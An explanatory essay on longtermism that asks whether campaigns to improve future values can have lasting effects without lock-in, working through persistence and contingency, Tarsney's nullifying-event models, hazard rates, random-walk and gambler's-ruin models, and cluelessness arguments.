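# Whether efforts to improve future values can have lasting effects without lock-in

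## What it means for an improvement in values to last

Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future, thousands or millions of years from now. Many longtermists have worked mainly on preventing human extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift over the last few years towards other aims, such as stopping a small group from gaining extreme power. Such work tries to make the future better if humanity survives. It includes attempts to change values (what people think is good, and whose interests they count) and the institutions that carry those values. There is much dispute about whether such attempts affect the far future at all.

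Suppose a campaigner persuades a parliament to extend its cruelty laws to farmed fish, and the law works. The campaign will matter in the year 3026 only if the protection survives until then and would not have been won anyway. For it to survive, later parliaments must not repeal it, and the state that enforces it must not collapse with nothing similar in its place. If another campaign would have won the same law thirty years later, then from that point on the world is much the same with or without the first campaign, however long the law stands.

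MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put these two tests into a formula. Let $T$ be the time for which some feature of the world lasts, given an event. Let $\Delta T$ be the part of that time owed to the event, and $\Delta V$ the value the event adds. Then

$$\Delta V = \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta T} \times T \times \frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

The three factors are significance (the value added per unit of extra time), persistence (how long the feature lasts) and contingency (the share of that time which depends on the event). Suppose the fish law lasts until 3026 whoever wins it, and would have passed thirty years later without this campaign. Its persistence is a thousand years, but its contingency is 30/1000, or 3%, because the campaign adds only thirty years of better treatment. Those thirty years are the reform's complement persistence,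 the time the unimproved state would have lasted without the campaign. Winning a very durable law can therefore be a very small achievement for the far future.

### Wash-out and the sceptic's dilemma

Wash-out happens when an action's expected effect on the future fades to nothing. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "washing-out hypothesis" for the idea that the expected differences between available actions shrink so fast over time that near-term effects usually matter most. They accept this for some decisions but deny it for the choices open to society as a whole.

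The word "expected" matters in that definition because almost any act changes the actual far future. The fish law alters who works where and who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, and the changes multiply from there. Greaves and MacAskill accordingly reject the claim that actual effects vanish. But nobody can tell in advance whether a reshuffling of births makes the year 3026 better or worse, so it gives no reason to act either way. The sceptic denies only that anyone can make the far future *predictably* better.

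Sceptics differ over how much washes out and how soon. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that even if an action were more likely to do good than harm a billion years from now, compounding probabilities would make its chance of doing good negligible. Hutchinson reports a strong intuition that effects wash out, often within years, but doubts how far to trust it about a world transformed by AI. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject what they call "persistence skepticism", the view that everything short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually washes out, including world wars and global dictatorships.

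Add the worry that permanence is itself a threat, and anyone who hopes to improve values faces a dilemma:

1. Improving the quality of the far future requires effects that last.
2. Ordinary effects fade.
3. Effects that do not fade are locked in.
4. Locking values in is dangerous, because present values are probably mistaken in ways that few people have noticed.
5. So work on values is either futile or dangerous.

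Work to improve the far future needs lasting effects almost by definition, but the claim that ordinary effects fade is empirical. It can be assessed using formal models in which an effect runs some risk each year of being wiped out, studies of how long old norms persist, and the record of constitutions and land grants. The direction of an effect also matters, since it may last for centuries and turn out to be one that nobody intended.

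The relationship between lasting and being locked in depends partly on how the terms are defined and partly on mechanisms, including whether institutions run by AI could make rules permanent. Lock-in is a worry because past societies have made moral errors, and a slaveholding society that had fixed its values permanently would have fixed its acceptance of slavery too. The danger depends on what becomes fixed. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, calls lock-in scary by default but allows that some kinds, such as locking in protections for human rights, could be good.

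### MacAskill's three conditions

Path dependence is the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. By itself this is common and often trivial (which side of the road a country drives on, for instance). The philosopher William MacAskill asks for a good deal more in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). To answer the wash-out objection, an effect must meet three conditions:

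- It could easily not have occurred, had history gone a different way.
- It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts, assuming that this is a long time.
- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

To count as lasting in this literature, an improvement in values must persist for an extremely long time. If civilisation lasts a million years, a law protecting fish that stands for a thousand years covers only 0.1% of that time, so it doesn't qualify. By ordinary standards such a reform would be very successful, and an effect that "washes out" in this sense may still outlast every state that exists today.

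MacAskill's own example of a possible success is the American founding. The Founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form, and gained in power, for over 250 years. If the United States wins a race to superintelligent AI, and if the order that follows includes AI-enforced institutions built on those ideas, the Founders will have steered the very long run in a direction they would have liked. MacAskill offers this only as a possibility, but it separates making values last a million years, which the Founders had no means of doing, from preserving them until somebody else has the means, which is what they would have done in this scenario.

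Extinction is usually the standard example of a lasting effect because humanity, once gone, would almost certainly not evolve again. Preventing it therefore seems to determine whether any civilisation exists in the distant future, and one need not predict what that civilisation will be like, as long as one thinks it will be better than nothing.

Even preventing extinction is not a clear-cut example of a lasting effect. MacAskill now thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals did not, and puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. On those estimates, preventing extinction mostly affects who occupies the region, and its value falls by roughly three quarters. Ben Millwood, in a comment on Hutchinson's post, adds that averting extinction this decade only delays it unless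 the risk later drops to a very low level and stays there. People who expect such a drop tend to cite space settlement. Millwood argues that if settling space makes the species that hard to destroy, it may do the same for ideas and social structures. A sceptic who exempts extinction from wash-out may therefore have to exempt other things too.

### Strict and broad senses of lock-in

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* defines lock-in strictly, as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it slightly less strictly, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

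The broad sense comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. On their definition, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if two things are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
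- After it, the uncertainty is significantly lower, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

Global value lock-in is the special case that concerns Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman most. Before the lock-in, powerful actors might come to adopt many different values. Afterwards, the values held by those in power all come from a far narrower range, and there is very little chance that anyone powerful will later adopt values outside it. They also count a lock-in that eventually ends, for example when the civilisation meets aliens after a billion years, as long as it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

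The uncertainty here is presumably what would remain for a very well-informed observer, not just anybody's ignorance. The paper's discussion of stability uses the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. If the same standard applies to lock-in, a lock-in event has to be something that happens in the world and closes off outcomes that were open until then. A historian's discovery of where society was heading all along would not count.

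Finnveden and colleagues prefer this loose definition of lock-in because a strict one, which requires that change be impossible, depends on a list of who might make the change and what options they have. That list becomes hard to draw up once people can create beings that do not want certain changes. MacAskill objects that the strict definition excludes the central cases. For example, if a ruler could give up power tomorrow but never will, nothing is locked in, strictly speaking, yet this is the kind of future that people who worry about lock-in have in mind.

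The broad sense has drawbacks too. It sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction, so no clear line separates lock-in from other kinds of path dependence, and MacAskill concludes that the difference is one of degree. Finnveden and colleagues also concede that the broad sense covers two very different situations. In one, someone rashly imposes their own best guess about how society should look. In the other, a thoughtful society has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so.

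Usage has not settled since. MacAskill and Assadi, writing a few months after MacAskill's essay, use a stricter definition, under which civilisation enters either a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave or that state's basin of attraction (the conditions from which a system drifts into the state). Even this definition does not require that leaving be impossible.

The dilemma looks strongest when "locked in" changes meaning partway through the argument. In the broad sense, a large and predictable effect that never fades counts as locked in almost automatically. But then it is not clear that lock-in is dangerous, since the term also covers the thoughtful society that could still change its mind. In the strict sense, lock-in is clearly dangerous, but an effect can last without being locked in. For example, a norm might last because each generation reexamines it and decides to keep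 it.

The sceptic can still restate the argument as an empirical claim. Perhaps norms that depend on repeated endorsement always give way eventually, and only arrangements that nobody can undo last very long. This version doesn't depend on how words are used, so we can answer it only with evidence.

### Fixing values, fixing procedures and shifting odds

The most direct way to make an improvement in values last is to fix a particular value. For example, a parliament might write the protection of fish into a constitution and forbid any later majority to amend the clause. If the clause rests on a mistake, such as a false belief about what is good for fish, later people cannot change it.

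Or the parliament might leave the content open and fix a procedure for revising it, for instance by guaranteeing free debate, regular votes and a periodic review of whose interests the law should count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They note that this might take some of the same techniques as locking in specific values. MacAskill similarly writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and "morally exploratory" values over narrow and unreflective ones (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

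However, a procedure is not neutral, because somebody has to choose who votes and what counts as reflection. A voting rule that gives no weight to fish, for example, may largely decide questions about fish. Fixing a procedure leaves later people freer than fixing an answer does, but the procedure's designers still influence what those people decide.

It is also possible to fix nothing and only shift the odds among later outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill describe the structure in abstract terms. Call a set of possible states of the world persistent if the world, once in it, can be expected to remain there for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such sets, $A$ and $B$, with $A$ the better, and that the world is in neither yet but may settle into one of them in the foreseeable future. An action that moves a probability $\Delta p$ from $B$ to $A$ then adds

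$$\Delta p \times (V_A - V_B)$$

in expected value, where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of ending up in each. If the fish campaign raises the chance of $A$ from 40% to 41%, at the expense of $B$, that single percentage point is worth a hundredth of the whole difference between two very long futures. The law itself can be long forgotten by then.

In this spirit, MacAskill and Assadi suggest letting major treaties lapse unless governments reauthorise them, temporarily banning claims on resources in space, and encouraging wide moral discussion before anything irreversible happens. The outcomes whose odds shift can themselves change over time. MacAskill argues that whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence could change the expected value of the long run, even if either country's system of government later changed dramatically.

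A shift in the odds keeps its value only if the world settles at some point. If it never does, later events will keep moving the odds, and the campaigner's percentage point will probably stop mattering. Finnveden and colleagues give one reason to expect the world to settle, which is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. So even a campaigner who refuses to bind anyone is relying on some later event to fix something. How free people are after that depends on whether the event fixes an answer about what to value or a way of looking for one.

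## Mathematical models of how effects fade or persist

A simple model of wash-out gives an effect some chance of ending each year, then calculates how much is left after a thousand or a million years. Such models can show which assumptions lead to wash-out, and whether an effect can last without lock-in. No model can show how long a law protecting farmed fish will stand, because someone has to supply the yearly chance that it ends.

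### Nullifying events

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives the most detailed models. They cover attempts to make a lasting difference by putting the world into a target state $S$ when it would otherwise have been in the complement $\neg S$ (any other state). The expected value of such an attempt depends on persistence (how likely the world is to stay in $S$), complement persistence (how likely it would otherwise have been to stay in $\neg S$), importance (how much better $S$ is than $\neg S$ at a given time), and tractability (how far people can raise the probability of $S$).

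In the fish example, $S$ is a world where the law protects farmed fish. The campaign stops making a difference if the law is repealed, or once a later campaign would have won the same law anyway. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events", negative if they take the world out of $S$ and positive if they put it there. "Exogenous" means that their timing doesn't depend on what the campaigner did. After the first such event, the state of the world no longer depends, in expectation, on whether the campaign succeeded.

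Persistence and complement persistence therefore collapse into one number, $r$, the expected number of nullifying events per year. If $r$ is constant, the chance that the difference still exists after $t$ years is

$$e^{-rt}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fish law faces a 0.5% chance of repeal each year, and that without the campaign somebody else would have had a 2% chance each year of winning it. Then $r$ is 2.5%, and the campaign's effect has about an 8% chance of surviving a century. Making repeal impossible raises this to only about 14%, because most of the risk comes from the chance that somebody else would have won the law anyway.

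Tarsney works through the case of extinction risk, where $S$ means roughly that an intelligent civilisation exists in the part of the universe reachable from Earth. This case is the easiest to quantify, but Tarsney says the model also fits efforts to improve political institutions or moral values. In the example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million either on public health, for a gain of 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk of extinction. The far future starts 1,000 years from now, and $t$ is measured from that point.

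The $1 million changes the probability of $S$ by $p$, which Tarsney sets at $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Tarsney reasons that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could surely raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point, and $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour. Tarsney chooses most of the other numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism as well.

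In the cubic growth model, civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and value grows with the number of stars inside that volume:

$$EV = p \int_0^{t_f} \big(v_e + v_s\, n((t-t_l)s)\big)\, e^{-rt}\, dt$$

Here $v_e$ is the yearly value of being in $S$ on Earth, $v_s$ is the yearly value per settled star, and $n(x)$ is the number of stars within distance $x$. Settlement starts at time $t_l$ and moves at speed $s$, a tenth of the speed of light. At $t_f$ the universe can no longer support life. In the steady state model nobody ever leaves the solar system, so the term for the stars drops out:

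$$EV = p\, v_e \int_0^{t_f} e^{-rt}\, dt$$

The results below come from Tarsney, in units where the public health option is worth 1.

| Nullifying events per year ($r$) | Cubic growth | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

In the cubic growth model, the long-term option is better if $r$ is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. In the steady state model, $r$ must be below about 0.000000012, or one every 83 million years. The thresholds differ so much because, over much of the range, cutting $r$ tenfold multiplies the value ten-thousandfold if civilisation is spreading through space, but only about tenfold if it isn't. The thresholds also depend heavily on the other inputs. If the $1 million changes the odds by one in ten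 billion, and the solar system comes to hold a hundred times as much value as now, the steady state threshold rises to 0.006 a year.

These thresholds don't apply directly to a fish law, which would need its own $p$, $v_e$, $v_s$ and $r$. Tarsney suspects that $r$ is significantly higher for values and institutions than for extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. Work on values could still be worthwhile if the other inputs are sufficiently better. A million dollars might well do more to change a norm than to change humanity's chance of survival, but the paper contains no estimate of this.

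### What uncertainty about the rate changes

Nobody knows $r$ to within several powers of ten, and averaging over its possible values gives a very different result from using a typical one. Tarsney supposes at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilisation expands through space and, if it does, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that $r$ is one in a million or lower. The probability of both could be as low as one in a million, but the long-term benefit in that case is 47 million times the near-term benefit, so the long-term option is still worth at least 47 times as much in expectation. Tarsney finds this uncomfortable. The case for longtermism still holds, but possibly only for people willing to stake everything on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

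Uncertainty also changes the shape of the fading. If an effect has lasted a thousand years, that is evidence that its hazard rate was low all along, so a forecaster who started out unsure should expect less risk in year 1,001 than in year 1. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works this out for a constant hazard that could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum $K$. The chance of surviving to time $t$, averaged over all those possible rates, is

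$$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt} \quad \text{for large } t$$

and the effective hazard falls towards $1/t$. To illustrate, take $K$ to be 1% a year. An effect with a known hazard of 0.5%, the middle of the range, has a chance of about one in $10^{22}$ of surviving 10,000 years. If the hazard could be anything from 0 to 1%, the chance is 1%.

Ord stresses that the change in this example is in the observer, who gradually learns which kind of thing is being observed, and that the thing itself gets no sturdier. Equivalently, in a population, the fragile members die off early and leave the robust ones behind. A campaigner deciding today can't choose from the survivors, though, because a new law is a draw from the whole mix, including the fragile ones. The result also requires that hazards can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every effect of a given kind runs at least some fixed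 minimum risk each year, survival eventually goes back to falling exponentially.

### Compounding over a billion years

Schwitzgebel's negligibility argument, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, applies the same arithmetic to a much longer period. An action today can make things better a billion years from now only if an unbroken chain of causes connects the two. At each stage, something could counteract the action or make it redundant. If the chance of a break is 50% per century, the chance that the chain survives all ten million centuries is less than one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

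A more generous version starts with a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values. After that there is only a 1% chance per million years that extinction or something else undoes the good work. A billion years contains a thousand such periods, and

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004%, before counting the initial 1%. Schwitzgebel isn't committed to these particular figures. The point is that people fail to appreciate how long a billion years is and how quickly chances multiply.

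This conflicts with Tarsney's results less than it seems to. A hazard of 1% per million years is about one in 100 million per year, the bottom row of the table, where the long-term option is better in both models. Schwitzgebel sets aside everything that happens in the first billion years, but in the cubic growth model about 99% of the expected value at that hazard arrives by then. Schwitzgebel is willing to plan a thousand years ahead. A reform that improved life for ten million years and then vanished would be worth making, even though it would fail by the billion-year standard.

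Both of Schwitzgebel's calculations also use a hazard that stays the same for as long as the clock runs. That assumption does nearly all the work. In general, as Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, explains, the chance of surviving to time $t$ depends on the sum of all the risks up to then:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(x)\, dx\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the hazard at time $x$. An event is bound to happen eventually only if this sum grows without limit. Some people never marry, for example, although at every age they had some chance of doing so.

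Suppose a reform starts with a hazard of 1% a year, and the hazard then shrinks by 2% a year. The risks over all of time add up to $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$, so the reform's chance of lasting forever is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. If the hazard shrinks by only 0.2% a year, the risks add up to 5 and the chance falls to $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Survival over a billion years can thus be likely, or at least far from negligible, even if the hazard never reaches zero.

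The hazard must fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite. If it falls in proportion to $1/t$, as in Ord's example of an unknown constant rate, the sum keeps growing and the effect eventually ends, though far later than under a constant hazard. A small floor on the hazard also limits how long the effect is likely to last. If the reform's hazard shrinks by 2% a year but every year carries an additional risk of one in a million, the chance of lasting a million years is about 22%, and the chance of lasting a billion is practically zero.

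*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason why the hazard of extinction might keep falling. As a society gets richer, it values extra consumption less and survival more, so it gives up more consumption for safety. With certain preferences, risk first rises with technology and then falls quickly enough for long-term survival to be possible. In that case, people could be living through a temporary period of danger.

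The same mechanism seems unlikely to protect a norm. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so a richer society buys more protection against it. A richer society has no such general reason to keep the fish law. It may be better able to afford the law, but also more inclined to rethink it, and a reform can end because people have found something better. Anyone who relies on a falling hazard for values needs a separate argument, such as that norms become established in schools and courts as they age, or that some technology makes them hard to remove.

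### Three kinds of drift

Many changes in values probably fade gradually, unlike laws, which come and go all at once. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If the future lasts a million years, an action that raises the whole curve by 1% is worth as much as 10,000 years at the average level. To allow for fading, one multiplies the effect by a decay curve, which starts at 1 and can fall to zero or settle at a positive level below 1.

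Ord thinks many proposals of this kind face a serious challenge because the improvement might have happened eventually anyway. If an improvement only brings all of progress forward by thirty years, it is worth roughly thirty times the difference between yearly value at the end of the future and yearly value today, no matter how long the future lasts.

The shape of the decay curve depends on how values change when nobody is trying to change them. As a crude simplification, suppose that a society's values lie on a scale from worse to better, and that a campaign moves them up one step.

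One possibility is mean reversion, where something such as human nature or economic pressure keeps pulling values back towards a long-run level. If each generation keeps 90% of any departure from that level, about 1.5% ($0.9^{40}$) of the campaign's effect remains after 40 generations, or about a thousand years. Random events also push values up and down, but these cancel out in expectation. To have a lasting effect, the campaigner would have to change the long-run level itself, and that change would have to persist.

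Alternatively, values might follow an unbounded random walk, moving up or down one step at a time with equal probability and with nothing pulling them back. Tarsney mentions this case in a footnote. If a campaign pushes a society from +2 to +3, the society's expected position is one step higher at every later time, even though it won't stay at +3 or reliably above +2. After 10,000 moves it will typically be around 100 steps from where it started, so nobody could detect the campaign's effect by observing the society, but the expected effect won't have shrunk.

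This is a counterexample to the claim that effects that do not fade are locked in. Nothing is fixed, and the range of likely outcomes keeps widening, which is the opposite of lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it. But the example requires an unbounded scale, and I doubt that a society's treatment of fish, for instance, could get better or worse without limit.

Putting ends on the scale is enough to bring wash-out back. In a bounded walk from 0 to 100, a society stays where it is when a move would take it past either end. Two societies that start at 50 and 51 and experience the same later events stay one step apart until the higher one is blocked at the top or the lower one at the bottom. They then meet and stay together permanently. Meeting takes 2,550 moves on average, and after 10,000 moves only about 1% of the expected effect is left.

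### Ends that nobody leaves

The results change if the ends are absorbing states, which the world never leaves once it enters them. Suppose step 100 is a good lock-in, step 0 is a bad one, and the world is equally likely to move up or down from any step in between. Mathematicians call this problem the gambler's ruin, after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until reaching a target or going bankrupt.

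Write $h(z)$ for the chance of finishing at the good end from step $z$. One move later the world is at $z-1$ or $z+1$, with equal probability, so

$$h(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(z-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(z+1)$$

It follows that

$$h(z+1) - h(z) = h(z) - h(z-1)$$

so every step up raises the chance by the same amount. Since $h(0) = 0$ and $h(100) = 1$, a hundred equal rises have to add up to 1, and each is one percentage point. The chance from step 50 is therefore 50%, and from step 51 it is 51%. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler’s Ruin*, gives the general result: a gambler who starts with $S$ coins and aims for $M$ succeeds with probability $S/M$.

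A campaign that moves values from step 50 to step 51 thus permanently adds one percentage point to the chance of the good outcome, although it locks nothing in. The gain is reversible, with an even chance that the next move returns the world to step 50. The campaign still matters in that case because the same move would otherwise have taken the world to step 49. By Norton's formula, a walk from the middle lasts 2,500 moves on average, during which later people can move values in either direction. A campaign that mistakenly moved values one step down would do equally lasting harm.

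The result depends heavily on the example's assumption that moves are fair. If each move instead goes up with probability 18/38 and down with probability 20/38, as in a bet on red in American roulette, Norton's formula for unfair games gives a chance of reaching the good end of only 0.51% from step 50 and 0.57% from step 51. The campaign's extra step raises that chance by about 0.06 percentage points instead of 1. A similar drift towards the good end would make the step matter about as little, because the good end would already be nearly certain. If societies tend strongly to converge on the same values, a push in the middle of the range changes very little, whether those values are good or bad.

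Real "absorbing" states may not be permanent either. If the good lock-in has a 1% chance of ending in each million years, a figure borrowed from Schwitzgebel, the campaign's contribution fades at that rate once the lock-in has happened. Almost all of it would remain after a million years and almost none after a billion.

### How long an improvement has to survive

In the fair walk, the campaign's expected effect does not shrink before the walk reaches an end. It does shrink if values revert towards a mean or if nullifying events keep occurring, and in those cases the timing of the lock-in matters. Ord notes that improving humanity's values before they become locked in could have a lasting impact. The improvement needs to survive only until the lock-in, as in the example of the American founding.

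In another invented example, an improvement has a half-life of 100 years, so half of its remaining expected effect disappears each century. The share left after $t$ years is $2^{-t/100}$, which is 87% if a lock-in comes after 20 years and 25% if it comes after 200. A campaign that would raise the chance of a good lock-in by one percentage point if lock-in happened today would raise it by 0.87 points in the first case and 0.25 in the second. These effects differ very little by the standards of the far future, and both are well above zero.

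If the date is unknown, but a lock-in has a constant chance $\mu$ of happening each year, the share of the effect that survives until it comes is, on average,

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + r}$$

where $r$ is the yearly rate at which the effect fades, about 0.7% for a half-life of 100 years. With a lock-in expected in 100 years on average, 59% survives. With one expected in 1,000 years, 13% does. Dates for a possible lock-in are a matter for forecasters, and they disagree a great deal.

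Complement persistence also matters here. If another campaign would win the fish law in thirty years, the first campaign has its full effect on a lock-in that comes after twenty years and almost none on one that comes after two hundred. An improvement that would have happened anyway can therefore be very valuable if it would otherwise have come after the lock-in.

All of this depends on rates of fading that historical records can't determine precisely. A norm with a constant 1% chance of ending each year would have about an 8% chance of lasting 250 years, so a 250-year record makes higher rates doubtful but is consistent with nearly any lower rate. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord uses to introduce the problem, initially treats every yearly chance of failure as equally likely and puts the chance that such a norm ends next year at 1 in 252. The same reasoning gives it an even chance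 of lasting about 250 more years and about a 0.025% chance of lasting another million.

Slow fading is just as hard to tell from no fading. An effect that keeps 99% of its strength per generation has only 0.004% left after a thousand generations, but it still has 90% after ten, and few historical measurements are precise enough to distinguish 90% from 100%. Economists had the same difficulty when they tested whether shocks to national output are permanent, because their standard tests have little power to distinguish a random walk from a series that returns very slowly to its trend. The two falling hazards above are also hard to tell apart early on. After 20 years the imaginary reform has an 85% chance of still standing in one case and 82% in the other, although its chances of lasting forever are 61% and 0.7%.

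The error can also run in the other direction, because an effect that mostly fades may leave a small permanent remainder. Suppose one reform loses nine tenths of its effect within two centuries and keeps the last tenth permanently, while another fades toward zero with a half-life of 1,000 years. For the first few centuries, the second reform looks far more durable. But over a million years, the first reform delivers the equivalent of about 100,000 years at full strength, and the second delivers about 1,400.

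## Whether anyone can foresee the direction of long-run effects

The models so far take it for granted that the campaigner moves values up the scale. Whether an effect lasts and whether anyone can tell beforehand that it will be good are separate questions, and a long life adds nothing to an effect of unknown sign. Suppose the fish law changes the value of each of the next $T$ years by an amount $v$, and $q$ is the chance that the change is for the better. If the change would be equally large in either direction, the law's expected value is

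$$(2q - 1)\,v\,T$$

When $q$ is 50%, the expected value is zero however large $T$ is. At 55%, a law that lasts a thousand years has the same expected value as one that is certain to do good for a hundred years.

The law's early effects are fairly clear, since fewer fish suffer. Its later effects could be good or bad. It might get people used to caring about the welfare of fish, so that fish farming eventually ends. Or it might reassure shoppers that farmed fish live well, and so prolong an industry that would otherwise have lost its customers.

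### Cluelessness

Philosophers call people clueless when they cannot tell which of their options has the better long-run consequences. Schwitzgebel thinks everyone is clueless about how their choices will affect the world a billion years from now. On his view, the case for preventing extinction is a series of plausible steps, and anyone can construct an equally plausible series that leads to a different conclusion. The argument from compounding risks is separate, and it grants that people can guess whether long-run effects will be good or bad.

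One of Schwitzgebel's counter-stories concerns values directly. Longtermists want humanity to take the risk of extinction seriously, and people learn best from hard experience, so in this story perhaps somebody should start a nuclear war. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and if it doesn't, it frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that period is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it.

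Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend this. He tells the story to show how easily people can attach numbers to a guess about the distant future, and how little they have to judge the result by. Unless someone has a much better reason than these stories provide, he suggests either treating the possible good and bad effects as exactly balanced, or treating an action's expected impact over a billion years as equal to its expected impact over the short to medium term. Nearly even odds wouldn't be enough to support this conclusion, because odds of 50.1% to 49.9% would still favour acting if the stakes were big enough.

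Some of these stories can be criticized, though. With the same numbers, the war improves humanity's odds only if the survivors stay more careful for about 5,000 years. If the lesson wears off after 1,000, the chance of survival falls to 12.7%, and the war was a mistake even by the story's own standard. So anyone who thinks that norms usually fade has a reason to reject the story. Hopeful stories about moral campaigns need the same check, since many of them also depend on a lesson lasting for millennia.

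Schwitzgebel also limits the claim to very long periods, and accepts that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over a thousand years. Schwitzgebel thinks our ignorance becomes total somewhere between a thousand and a billion years out, but doesn't claim to know when.

### Symmetric priors and weak evidence

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses "washing out" to describe how an act's possible good and bad effects can cancel. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into the founder's chief opponent. Either accident could change history permanently, yet the expected effect of driving is still small because these possibilities offset each other.

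The argument starts from what someone should believe before seeing any evidence. A person who knows nothing about an option's long-run value has no reason to favour either sign, so the prior (the starting distribution of belief) should be symmetric around zero. Evidence about the long run is usually weak, and weak evidence leaves beliefs close to where they started. In one formal version, which Thorstad takes from economics, the true value $U$ has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_U^2$, and a forecast $s$ equals $U$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The value to expect after seeing the forecast is

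$$E[U \mid s] = D\,s, \qquad D = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}$$

If the noise has nine times the variance of the prior, $D$ is 0.1, and a forecast of 100 units of benefit justifies expecting only 10.

$D$ gets smaller as forecasting gets harder, but it never reaches zero or changes the forecast's sign, so a large enough forecast is still large after the discount. Thorstad therefore claims only that long-run effects outweigh short-run ones in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose, and combines this argument with evidence that few effects persist at all. Thorstad's argument also doesn't require perfect symmetry, which may be the wrong description anyway when there are substantial reasons on both sides and nobody can weigh them, as with the fish law.

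The direction of long-run effects can be hard to judge even in hindsight. Rome's sacking of Carthage strengthened the empire and changed the course of Western civilisation, but Thorstad points out that it is still very hard to say whether the change was good or bad. Part of the difficulty is that value has many dimensions. One can estimate how many malaria deaths a bed net programme will prevent, but its overall value also depends on how it affects population, economic growth and public services. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad suggests that a premature move towards world government might lead to tyranny, or to a failure that delays better systems by several centuries.

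### Why accidents may lean towards harm

In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2024) argue that unintended effects are more likely to be bad than good. They are replying to an argument for optimism in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which is that people sometimes do good because it is good but rarely do harm because it is harmful. They accept this, but say that most of what people do to strangers and later generations is a side-effect of something else. They think these side-effects are more often bad because a living body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, and damage to any one part can stop the whole. For example, anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people in an afternoon, but almost nobody could save as many in that time.

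Harm may also last longer than benefits, since death is permanent while a good life needs constant upkeep. If the same is true of institutions, a reform's unintended damage could outlast its intended benefit.

This is a good reason to be careful with anything that could break a working system, but it is less clearly a reason to avoid campaigns to change values. Such a campaign has to be compared with doing nothing, which has side-effects too. A society that never reconsiders fish farming will build more farms, which will have unintended consequences. The argument also assumes that the existing system works well. People who think the current treatment of farmed animals is a moral disaster don't expect most disruptions of it to make things worse.

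### What forecasting records show

The best-known evidence on long-range forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts from specialists in politics and economics in the 1980s. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) warns against reading too much into this, because accuracy declined only *towards* chance, and by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The "long-term" forecasts in those results also looked mostly three to five years ahead, because few of the longer ones had come due.

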